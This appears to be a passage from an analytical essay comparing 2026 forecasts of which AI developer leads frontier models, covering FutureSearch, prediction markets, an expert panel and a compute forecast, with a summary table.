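There are few published forecasts of who will lead, and most cover only 2026. Early in 2026, FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would be first at the end of the year. Google had the best average rank across model quality, data, computing power, talent and automated research, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and AI-assisted research. With less than four weeks left in the year, the forecast looks right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and by 179.4 to 176.4 on Anthropic's own index, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration.

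FutureSearch picked the right winner, although some of its inputs were poor. It ranked xAI second for computing power and OpenAI fourth, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first of the five and xAI last. FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and research than to chips, which agrees with the worked example, where the age of the methods matters most. But there were three strong candidates, so one correct pick could also be luck.

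By the summer, gamblers agreed with FutureSearch. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* says that traders on the betting site Polymarket overwhelmingly backed Anthropic. Another site, Kalshi, has a narrower market on whose model will top LiveBench's coding average on 31 December. In August, traders there gave Anthropic a chance of nearly 60%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). But a panel of eight experts gave OpenAI 36.7% and Anthropic 35.0%, mainly because OpenAI might still release a new specialised coding model.

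The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that weren't listed in the market. That is plausible, because the small company Abacus.AI had tuned a version of Kimi K3 that was in fifth place, ahead of the original. An outsider can come close on one test by adapting another developer's open-weight model, for a tiny fraction of $50 billion.

| Forecast | Made in | For | Choice | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
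|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | Anthropic | Looks right |
| Polymarket traders | July 2026 | 2026 | Anthropic | Looks right |
| Kalshi traders | August 2026 | 31 December 2026, coding only | Anthropic | Open |
| Expert panel | August 2026 | 31 December 2026, coding only | OpenAI, narrowly | Open |
| Dean | April 2025 | 2027 | OpenAI, as an assumption | Open |

Dean's forecast extends furthest ahead, but it assumes that OpenAI leads in 2027 only to illustrate how computing power might be divided. Its figures for computing power have held up well. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and OpenAI probably went from 1.7 million to about 7 million during the year. The forecast for training runs was much less accurate, at least for Anthropic. Dean expected the leader to finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February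 2026, at least forty times the computation used to train most of that year's Claude models.

None of these forecasters picked an outsider, but that is only weak evidence that an outsider starting now won't catch up. All the forecasts for 2026 covered less time than a newcomer needs to build its first model, so they were effectively about companies that already had one.
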